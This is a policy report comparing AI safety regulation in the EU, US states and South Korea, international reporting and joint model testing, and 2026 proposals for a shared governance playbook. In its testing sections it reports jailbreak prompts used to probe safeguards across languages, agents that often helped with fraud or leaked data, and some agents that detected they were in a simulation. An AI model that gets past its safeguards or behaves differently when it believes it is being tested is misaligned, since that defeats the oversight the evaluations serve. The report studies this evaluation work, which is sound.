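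The safety chapter makes a developer's voluntary safety framework more like a regulatory filing. A signatory must write a framework and submit it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable levels of risk, explains why it considers a given level acceptable, and holds back or takes other action if the risk is too high. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, and it must protect the model's weights against at least insiders and non-state attackers. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

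The Code also requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment, which covers four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could check all of this from appointments and budgets, and the study includes a detailed checklist for the allocation. The same commitment requires a "healthy risk culture", which is hard to audit, as is the World Economic Forum's culture of mutual trust.

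A signatory does not have to publish its full framework. The AI Office sees the complete text, but the public may get only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to manage the risks. This allows Mistral AI to be a signatory to the Code even though METR listed it in December 2025 as having published no framework.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the legal duties that the Code helps companies meet. The duties come from the Act, so they also apply to Meta, which didn't sign the Code. The Office can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, and the Commission has promised to focus on whether they do. Other companies have to explain how else they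 meet the Act's requirements. Only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity, so the Office can still conclude that a signatory that follows the Code has done too little.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on the developers. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other required topics, how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, test against them, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, secure model weights and manage the dangers of using a model internally. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

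The law makes a developer's own promises enforceable, but it doesn't set a threshold, prescribe a test or require an official to approve the framework. If a company writes that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons and then fails to test one, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Materially false statements about how the company follows its framework are also violations. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, when the law was already in force. A company that makes a material change like this must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent.

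New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban. Illinois will require annual independent audits, which neither New York nor California requires.

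This approach perversely rewards vague commitments. If a developer promises to halt when a model scores 6 out of 10 on a test, the attorney general could prove that it broke the promise, but a developer that promises to "consider appropriate measures" can do almost anything and remain compliant. Companies may therefore write vaguer frameworks now that the text is binding, much as New York employers kept unflattering audits to themselves.

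The Future of Life Institute saw fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence against this worry. Because the frameworks are public, critics can also compare a vague one with a rival's. The approach avoided Europe's long wait for a committee. However, its penalties are small compared with Europe's, where the maximum fine for a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover would be €300 million.

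### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines elements of the European and American approaches. Like the EU, it regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies that provide such systems must have a risk management plan, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and have people supervise the system.

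South Korea's threshold for the most capable models is the same as California's, 10^26 operations. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. It reports the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, so the government learns more than the public does. The developer still chooses most of its tests. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. For now, a large developer probably has more reason to worry about its relations with the ministry than about the fine.

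### What remains the company's choice

| Law | What the law fixes | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Topics to address, assessment before sale, starting dates | The measure of bias and the acceptable gap, at least until a standard settles them |
| EU, most capable models | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, with a regulator that can intervene | Risk levels and most tests, subject to the AI Office's objections |
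| California and New York | Duty to publish a framework on set topics and follow it | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| South Korea | Duty to manage risks and, for the largest models, report to the ministry | Most tests and the acceptable level of risk |

The differences would matter most after a bad test result. Suppose a developer's framework forbids release if a model scores above 6 on a test of help with biological weapons, and the next model scores 7. The developer decides the test is too sensitive and raises the limit to 8. In California, it could publish the new framework with its reasons and release the model, as long as its reasons were honest. In the EU, the AI Office could reject the new limit and keep the model off the market, but it would have to base its case on the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit for the test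 score.

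## Making reports and tests comparable across countries

Regulators in Brussels and California may never agree on whether a developer can raise its limit from 6 to 8, but both would benefit from knowing how other companies' models did on the same test. Results can be compared only if companies answer the same questions, testers use the same methods, or somebody matches one country's requirements to another's. Governments have tried all three approaches since 2023, but so far none requires a country to accept another's results.

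### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI later that year. The code lists 11 actions, such as reporting publicly on a system's limitations, sharing information about incidents and helping people identify AI-generated content. Most of the actions are still principles. One is to have "robust security controls", but the code includes no test for whether controls are robust.

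The OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025 to show what companies do under the code. The first version had 39 questions on seven subjects: identifying risks, managing risks and securing systems, informing users, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The reports were between 9 and 60 pages long.

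The reports are hard to compare, partly because they describe different things. Thirteen organisations wrote about practices across the whole organisation, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Many questions were only about whether an organisation did something, so the answers often confirmed, for example, that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of training data. Most reports did not clearly separate what an organisation already did from what it planned to do, and few included figures such as error rates. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which the organisation could later change.

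Two developers could both truthfully report that they protect their model weights from theft, even if one requires two approvals for every copy and hired testers last month to attempt a theft, while the other has a policy that it hopes to test next year. For readers to tell them apart, the reporting form would have to require the date of the last test and the number of attempts that succeeded.

Companies may not welcome such questions. Bogen and colleagues report that when University of Tokyo researchers earlier interviewed 11 participating organisations, some objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Scoring would help the best companies stand out but also expose gaps at the others.

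The OECD released version 2.0 in late May 2026. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, explain that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The new version also includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions, and it distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications or use them. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and the OECD received 31 reports between June and September.

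The most detailed findings on risk management so far concern agents. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, and 16 explained how they manage agents over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This matters because the bank's chatbot in the earlier example is a much greater risk if it can move money as well as read account records. Even a small firm can make this assessment. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees and asks of each tool "what it could do without human action".

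These counts are more useful than 24 essays, but they still measure what companies chose to write. The other 18 organisations with agents may assess the whole system without having mentioned it. A tick-box would get a clear answer from each of them, although a company could tick it without doing the assessment. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but do not verify the substance of its answers. The reports are therefore more useful to a customer deciding what to ask a supplier than to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe.

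### One test in ten languages

Joint testing avoids some of these problems because the testers produce the evidence themselves. The main group doing it is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint exercise, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested one model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results.

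The second exercise asked whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how it worked:

1. The testers chose 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, which is known as jailbreaking, and 148 concerned privacy. The rest covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, with 100 prompts each.
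2. Members translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though not all of the prompts into every language. Native speakers checked the translations.
3. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
4. A third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes graded the answers too. Where they disagreed, the human grade counted.

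On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

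The AI grader's reliability varied much more than the testers would have liked.

| Language | Answers on which the AI and human graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a professional. The AI grader accepted the warning as sufficient, but the human grader thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

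Errors like this can hide the differences the test is meant to measure. Suppose human graders would accept 85% of a model's answers in English and 70% in Japanese. If the AI grader were accurate in English but wrongly accepted another 19% of the Japanese answers, it would accept 89% of them in total, and the model would look safer in Japanese than in English.

Translation caused other problems. A Telugu question about a man's family produced incoherent text that switched to English and placed an American actress in Reykjavik. The answer could not usefully be called safe or unsafe, so the testers added a "not applicable" category. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the graders judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, under which some of the requests were no longer improper. The Cantonese test also left out jailbreaking, which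 caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages, so its low figure in the table is not really comparable with theirs.

To check whether their results were repeatable, the testers did three runs in English and two in Japanese, which they judged consistent enough. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests independently on slightly different set-ups. However, the published results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few graders. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. The rest may reflect stricter graders in some countries than in others.

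### Testing agents was harder

The third exercise tested two AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents behaved safely in only 46% and 23% of the fraud and leakage tasks on average. The two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders, so no single correction would fix their scores.

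Testers had to translate software tools as well as prompts. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool meant to look it up, so the tool failed. The agents also failed to complete about 30% of the harmless English tasks, so weak safeguards were not the only problem. If an agent fails to send a stolen password because it can't work out how, the test doesn't show whether it would have refused. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation.

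Each language had only 156 tasks. At a pass rate of 40%, chance gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences a regulator might want to act on. Seah and colleagues recognise this and rightly treat the exercise mainly as a lesson in method.

### What the testers agreed

In February 2026, the network published eight practices on which its members agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out:

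1. Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
2. Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
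7. Estimate the uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

An auditor could check some of these, such as whether a report estimates its uncertainty. Others are closer to principles. For example, "Consider different languages" does not specify how many languages to include or what to do if a model fails in one. The members also left several questions open, including how to test whole AI systems, how much information to share about dangerous capabilities, and how flexible a report template should be.

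NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first best-practice guide, followed in July and is more specific. It recommends that testers comparing models always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but not necessarily the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. If one institute spends a week refining its prompts and gets 60%, while another uses the default settings and gets 40%, the gap may be due only to the first institute's extra work. The guide therefore asks testers to record each change and its effect. It also recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample, a precaution the Japanese results justify.

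However, the guide covers only automated tests of models, not how to interpret the results. It excludes studies of how much a model helps people with a task, expert assessments of its abilities, attempts to break its safeguards, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Anthropic relied heavily on such studies and assessments when it decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. Countries can now compare benchmark scores more reliably, but they have no agreed way to compare the evidence behind the most serious release decisions.

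The network's members also have different aims for it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation aims to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim could make it harder to persuade China, which is not a member, to adopt the network's methods, though it may not prevent agreement on how to calculate a margin of error.

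### What a crosswalk keeps and loses

Companies that sell in several countries also face different rules in each. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes the landscape as "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman (2026), Salesforce's head of ethics, calls fragmentation "the real threat" and complains that countries define risk and transparency differently. Salesforce has an interest in simpler rules, but countries do define these terms differently. A crosswalk is meant to help by showing where the definitions overlap.

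One of the best-known crosswalks matches NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework and software toolkit. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and NIST published it in October 2023. It shows users how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

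Its first row covers Govern 1, the NIST outcome that an organisation's policies and practices for AI risk should be "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". NIST (2023) matches this to 17 clauses of AI Verify under nine headings, including transparency, safety, security, fairness and data governance. Because the row matches the two by subject matter, a company that has followed AI Verify can see which of its documents are likely to be relevant to Govern 1 and avoid writing them again.

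The row does not show whether a company needs all 17 clauses or only some. If the seller of the hiring tool meets the three fairness clauses, it has done something towards Govern 1 but may have no security policy. The row also does not show which clause, if any, establishes that the policies are "implemented effectively", which is the hardest part to prove. The match is even weaker in the other direction, because a company could satisfy Govern 1 with good policies and still lack the results of any particular test that AI Verify calls for.

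Matching an outcome to a single clause can also lose part of the outcome's meaning. In its crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST pairs the outcome on retiring AI systems safely with a clause on "AI system operation and monitoring". Monitoring may reveal that a system should be retired, but the bank could monitor its chatbot perfectly and still have no plan for deleting customers' data when it retires the chatbot.

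The number of crosswalks could also become unmanageable. Matching ten frameworks directly to one another would take 45 tables, while matching nine of them to the tenth would take only nine. NIST's framework already serves somewhat as this shared reference, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables linking the framework to several ISO standards and AI Verify. But a company going from AI Verify to ISO 42001 through NIST's framework has to rely on two loose matches in a row. A crosswalk helps an auditor find a company's evidence, but the auditor still has to read both requirements before accepting the same document for each.

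### Assessing countries and human rights

Other international tools cover more than the model and its developer. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology examines whether a country is prepared to apply the organisation's 2021 Recommendation, covering its laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Dozens of countries have used it. Chile was one of the first to complete the assessment, and it updated its national AI policy in 2024. The assessment can reveal that a country has a law on automated decisions but no officials able to test the software. It doesn't assess whether a particular hiring tool is fair, and a government that helps to assess itself may be more lenient than an outsider.

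The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor first studies the system and its setting, then consults the people it may affect, rates the possible harms and plans how to reduce them. The ratings depend on how serious a harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is.

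Applied to the hiring tool, the method would draw attention to factors an impact ratio leaves out, such as whether rejected applicants can appeal and whether the same software screens most of the jobs in a town. But its ratings would be harder to compare. Two teams could rate the same tool differently because they spoke to different people, and the right rating could also differ between a country with strong employment tribunals and one with none.

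### Languages and settings that the tests miss

Critics can fairly object that tests designed by a few mostly rich countries do not show how AI behaves elsewhere. Kenya is the network's only African member, and no South American country belongs to it. The network chose its test languages partly based on which native speakers its members had available. Neither the second nor the third exercise included Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese or Bengali, which together have more than a billion speakers.

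AI graders are the cheapest substitute for human graders, but they would be least reliable in countries that don't have enough people to do the grading. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews earlier research on how well AI graders agree with people, including a study in which agreement was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. Average agreement in that study was 0.49 when the graders compared two answers and 0.31 when they scored one answer at a time, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

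Translation alone is not enough either. Most of the tasks in the agent exercise came from public datasets in English, and they carried over assumptions about which websites people use and how fraud works. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools, covering threats such as phishing and impersonation. Ten tasks are too few to measure much, but they show that a member can add its own concerns to a shared test.

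The existing tests are still useful despite this objection. In the language exercise, the two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry choosing between the models would want to know this, and an English test would not have revealed it. But local tasks reduce comparability, because a model that fails Kenya's fraud tasks and passes Japan's has taken two different tests. Testers could address this by giving every country a common set of tasks and letting each add its own, as long as they report the two scores separately.

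## Who has proposed a shared international playbook

Someone has to choose a shared test before countries can compare scores on it, and the scores will matter little unless someone also decides what follows from a bad one. Governments, companies and researchers made at least seven proposals in 2026 for making such decisions across borders, and a document with "playbook" in its title predates them all.

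### A playbook for small states

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) compiled the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) with Rwanda's technology ministry and contributions from 24 other countries. It is a guide for members of the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries that Singapore helped to set up at the United Nations in 1992. Members had said they lacked money, data and AI specialists, and that their home markets were too small for economies of scale.

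The four chapters cover skills and infrastructure, uses of AI in industry and government, trust, and international partnerships. Each combines short advice with examples from member countries. In Rwanda, for instance, where there is about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, call-centre nurses use chatbots that guide them through questions to find the most urgent cases. New Zealand's privacy commissioner has explained how the 13 principles in the country's Privacy Act apply at each stage of an AI system, from collecting training data to acting on a model's answer.

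None of this gives an auditor much to check. The advice on testing is to use free tools such as AI Verify, because testing can be expensive. IMDA does not specify which tests to run, what result is good enough or who should review it. A health ministry could follow all the advice and never find out how often its chatbot sends an urgent case to the back of the queue. Estonia's example comes closest to a requirement. The country trains 10% of its public employees each year, which an auditor could confirm from training records, but the figure applies only to Estonia and measures training rather than safety.

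IMDA calls the document a "compilation of best practices" and a starting point for discussion, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking penalties. A ministry with three people working on AI may well learn more from Rwanda's experience than from a technical standard. But the document is a playbook only in a loose sense, and the 2026 proposals are meant to be firmer.

### What the Paris signatories promised

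The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is the most concrete text that several governments and frontier developers have signed together. President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and the French presidency published the resulting declaration. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) describes the declaration as building on earlier efforts such as the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments.

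The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead named six countries and ten companies, and two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

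The wording is firm on some subjects and very soft on others.

| Subject | Strength | What the signatories wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting models down | Commitment | Developers will have ways to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use |
| Test results | Agreement | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
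| Evaluation and risk management | Commitment | Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for frontier models |
| Whistleblowers | Commitment | Policymakers will offer them confidential channels |
| Outside evaluation | Qualified commitment | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Liability | Recognition | Laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
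| Removal of a model's safeguards | Acknowledgement | This is a risk, and open models also have benefits worth preserving |
| Incident reports | Recognition | Common categories and timely sharing would be valuable |
| A mechanism for cooperating on incidents | Exploration | Signatories see value in exploring whether one would help and what it would cover |

The shutdown promise is the easiest to audit. An auditor could pick a day, ask the developer to stop a training run, and time the shutdown. But the signatories set no time limit, so a developer that needs two minutes and one that needs two days could both claim to have kept it.

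The promise to create a common framework is closest to a playbook, but so far it has no deadline and nobody has been named to draft the framework. The commitment to outside evaluation is even weaker, because developers need only act in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which could let a company carry on as before.

Signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so the requirements vary by country. A developer whose government has recognised no such standard has nothing to comply with, and the declaration doesn't oblige the government to write one.

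Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power, and also observes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. Exclusion from markets would be serious for a developer, but the signatories did not agree to this condition, and France could hardly impose it without the rest of the EU.

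### Drafting through the United Nations

The proposals differ most on who should write the common text. Several would give the task to the United Nations, whose main forum on the subject is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Reports differ on how many took part. The United Nations reported delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the same figures, taken from the summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The co-chairs ran the meeting, so their figures are probably the most reliable.

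The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

1. AI has great promise, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build real capacity, not just access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
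4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these is a requirement. The fourth comes closest to a playbook because the co-chairs also want "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", according to the full wording in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But these are the co-chairs' own observations, which no country negotiated or adopted.

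Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, co-led the Dialogue's discussions on safe and secure AI. They went considerably further in September, in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026). They argue that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also argue that incidents should be monitored and reported.

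They want the UN to build a "common reference baseline" from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's Recommendation, and the ISO and NIST standards that engineers use. Each country could then see which minimum rules others already have and decide what to add. A few countries would also run joint regulatory sandboxes, as financial regulators already do, to let companies try out products under supervision.

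Starting from existing texts would save years, but they contain no agreed thresholds. The Seoul signatories each promised to set their own, and UNESCO's Recommendation concerns ethics in general. The thresholds, the hardest part of the baseline, would therefore have to be developed from scratch, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay don't suggest who should do it.

A more detailed plan came from New York University in January. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a single Roadmap with six annexes. Three of them could lead to audits:

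- A framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.
- Guidelines for governments' own use of AI, which would set minimum requirements for procurement, independent audit and human oversight, and would cover private contractors.
- A mechanism for linking countries' rules, with minimum documentation and templates for mutual recognition.

The other annexes cover information integrity, access to computing power and data, and the roles of existing institutions. The UN's scientific panel on AI would supply evidence. Drafting would take two years: six months to settle the scope, a year of discussions, and six months to turn a "zero draft" into a text for the General Assembly.

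The guidelines for governments may be the easiest of the three to start with. A government doesn't need a foreign developer's consent to demand audit rights in its own contracts, and any country could adopt the same clause.

Camelli and de Mooij want governments to negotiate the annexes, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want scientific evidence to feed into the Dialogue's "negotiating process" before its next session in May 2027. But the United Nations states that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and that its only outcome is a summary by the co-chairs. Under either plan, countries would have to change the Dialogue's mandate or negotiate somewhere else.

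After the first session, De Mooij wrote in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that he expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. He acknowledges that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

### The Bridgetown call

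On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica, countries would share safety measures and testing methods, agree on standards and minimum transparency rules, have independent bodies evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and get help putting this into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year.

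The list would make a good table of contents for a playbook, and one year is half the time set out in Camelli and de Mooij's plan. But Guterres can only ask states to begin talks, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asked governments, businesses, lenders and charitable foundations to put more money into AI capacity in developing countries.

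Some participants also wanted tighter control of the most powerful models. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The Paris signatories cite the same call.

### Drafting by companies and smaller groups

The heads of three leading AI companies prefer a smaller group of countries. At a lunch during the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic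 wanted to exclude China and suggested cooperating on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to take the offer, but says that governments and civil society must join the companies in the process and that the result must be enforceable. It also points out that the companies have a commercial interest in common rules, since different rules in each country would split their market. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The companies' interest doesn't make common rules bad for everyone else.

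*Want AI you can trust?* by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposes a federated network instead of a central drafter. AI safety institutes in different countries and regions would share test methods, data and common formats for reporting incidents. The plan is modelled on the internet, which many independent organisations run on shared technical standards. It would also give regional bodies such as the Smart Africa AI Council a bigger role, so that countries outside the main AI powers help develop the methods instead of only receiving them.

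Microsoft would put governments in charge. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, says they should set the requirements and oversee compliance but build on standards that industry has already developed. Its international proposals are the most specific in the group:

- **Testing.** Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators. One country could then recognise another's assessment where the requirements and methods are equivalent.
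- **Customers.** Providers would follow a common baseline for checking who is buying very large amounts of computing power or access to risky capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access.
- **Incidents.** Reports in every country would contain the same basic fields, and governments would name points of contact and practise for severe incidents together.

The customer checks are a particularly clear example of why a shared minimum is useful, because an anonymous buyer refused by a cloud provider in one country can go to a provider in another that asks fewer questions. Microsoft doesn't say who would decide whether two testing methods are equivalent, and that decision could easily cause the most argument.

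The plan goes well beyond what Microsoft signed in Paris a few weeks earlier, when it agreed that sharing information on incidents would be valuable and promised to support outside evaluation where appropriate. Microsoft now wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It sells its services in many countries and would save money if one assessment counted in several, but mandatory tests would also add to its costs if its own models became advanced enough to require them.

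### Who would check, and what a breach would cost

Most of the proposals are much clearer about what developers should do than about what happens if they don't.

| Proposal | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Bogantes Zamora and Finlay | Independent testers, not named | Not specified |
| Camelli and de Mooij | Independent auditors for governments' systems, otherwise mostly open | Enforceable rules on information integrity, otherwise not specified |
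| Paris Declaration | National authorities and independent evaluators | Not specified |
| Executives at the G7 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Brookings | Auditors, with governments overseeing the process | Binding enforcement, as in finance |
| Microsoft | The company, outside assessors and, for the most advanced models, governments | Legal limits that could extend to access to computing power |
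| Atlantic Council | A network of institutes | Not specified |
| Guterres in Bridgetown | Independent evaluators and overseers | Not specified |

Brookings offers two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that fail to meet them risk being blacklisted and cut off from financial markets. The Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold are instead enforced by each country's own regulator.

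The Basel approach would suit AI better at first. A blacklist works only if the countries imposing it control something the blacklisted country needs, which in AI would probably be chips or computing power. A speaker at the UN Dialogue said the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%, according to a UN transcript. Few countries could make a blacklist effective without American help, and none could easily use one against the United States. National enforcement requires less leverage, because a country that writes the common tests into its own law can apply them to any developer selling there, as the EU already does with its AI Act.

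However, the standards Brookings has in mind mostly cover market issues, such as whether smaller developers can get computing power and connect their applications to the big companies' models. A breach would have consequences, but the standards wouldn't necessarily stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make weapons. Combining Microsoft's tests with Brookings' enforcement would come closer to a playbook for severe risks than either does alone.

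### The United States and China

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, though the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Both countries had endorsed a declaration with 84 others in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), that declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics called it too generic to protect the public.

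The contrast suggests that broad agreement requires vague wording, although two declarations are too few to prove it. Governments may also have stayed away from Paris because they had little time to review the text, or because of the host. The number of leaders who had signed doubled in two weeks, so a specific text can attract more countries after its launch.

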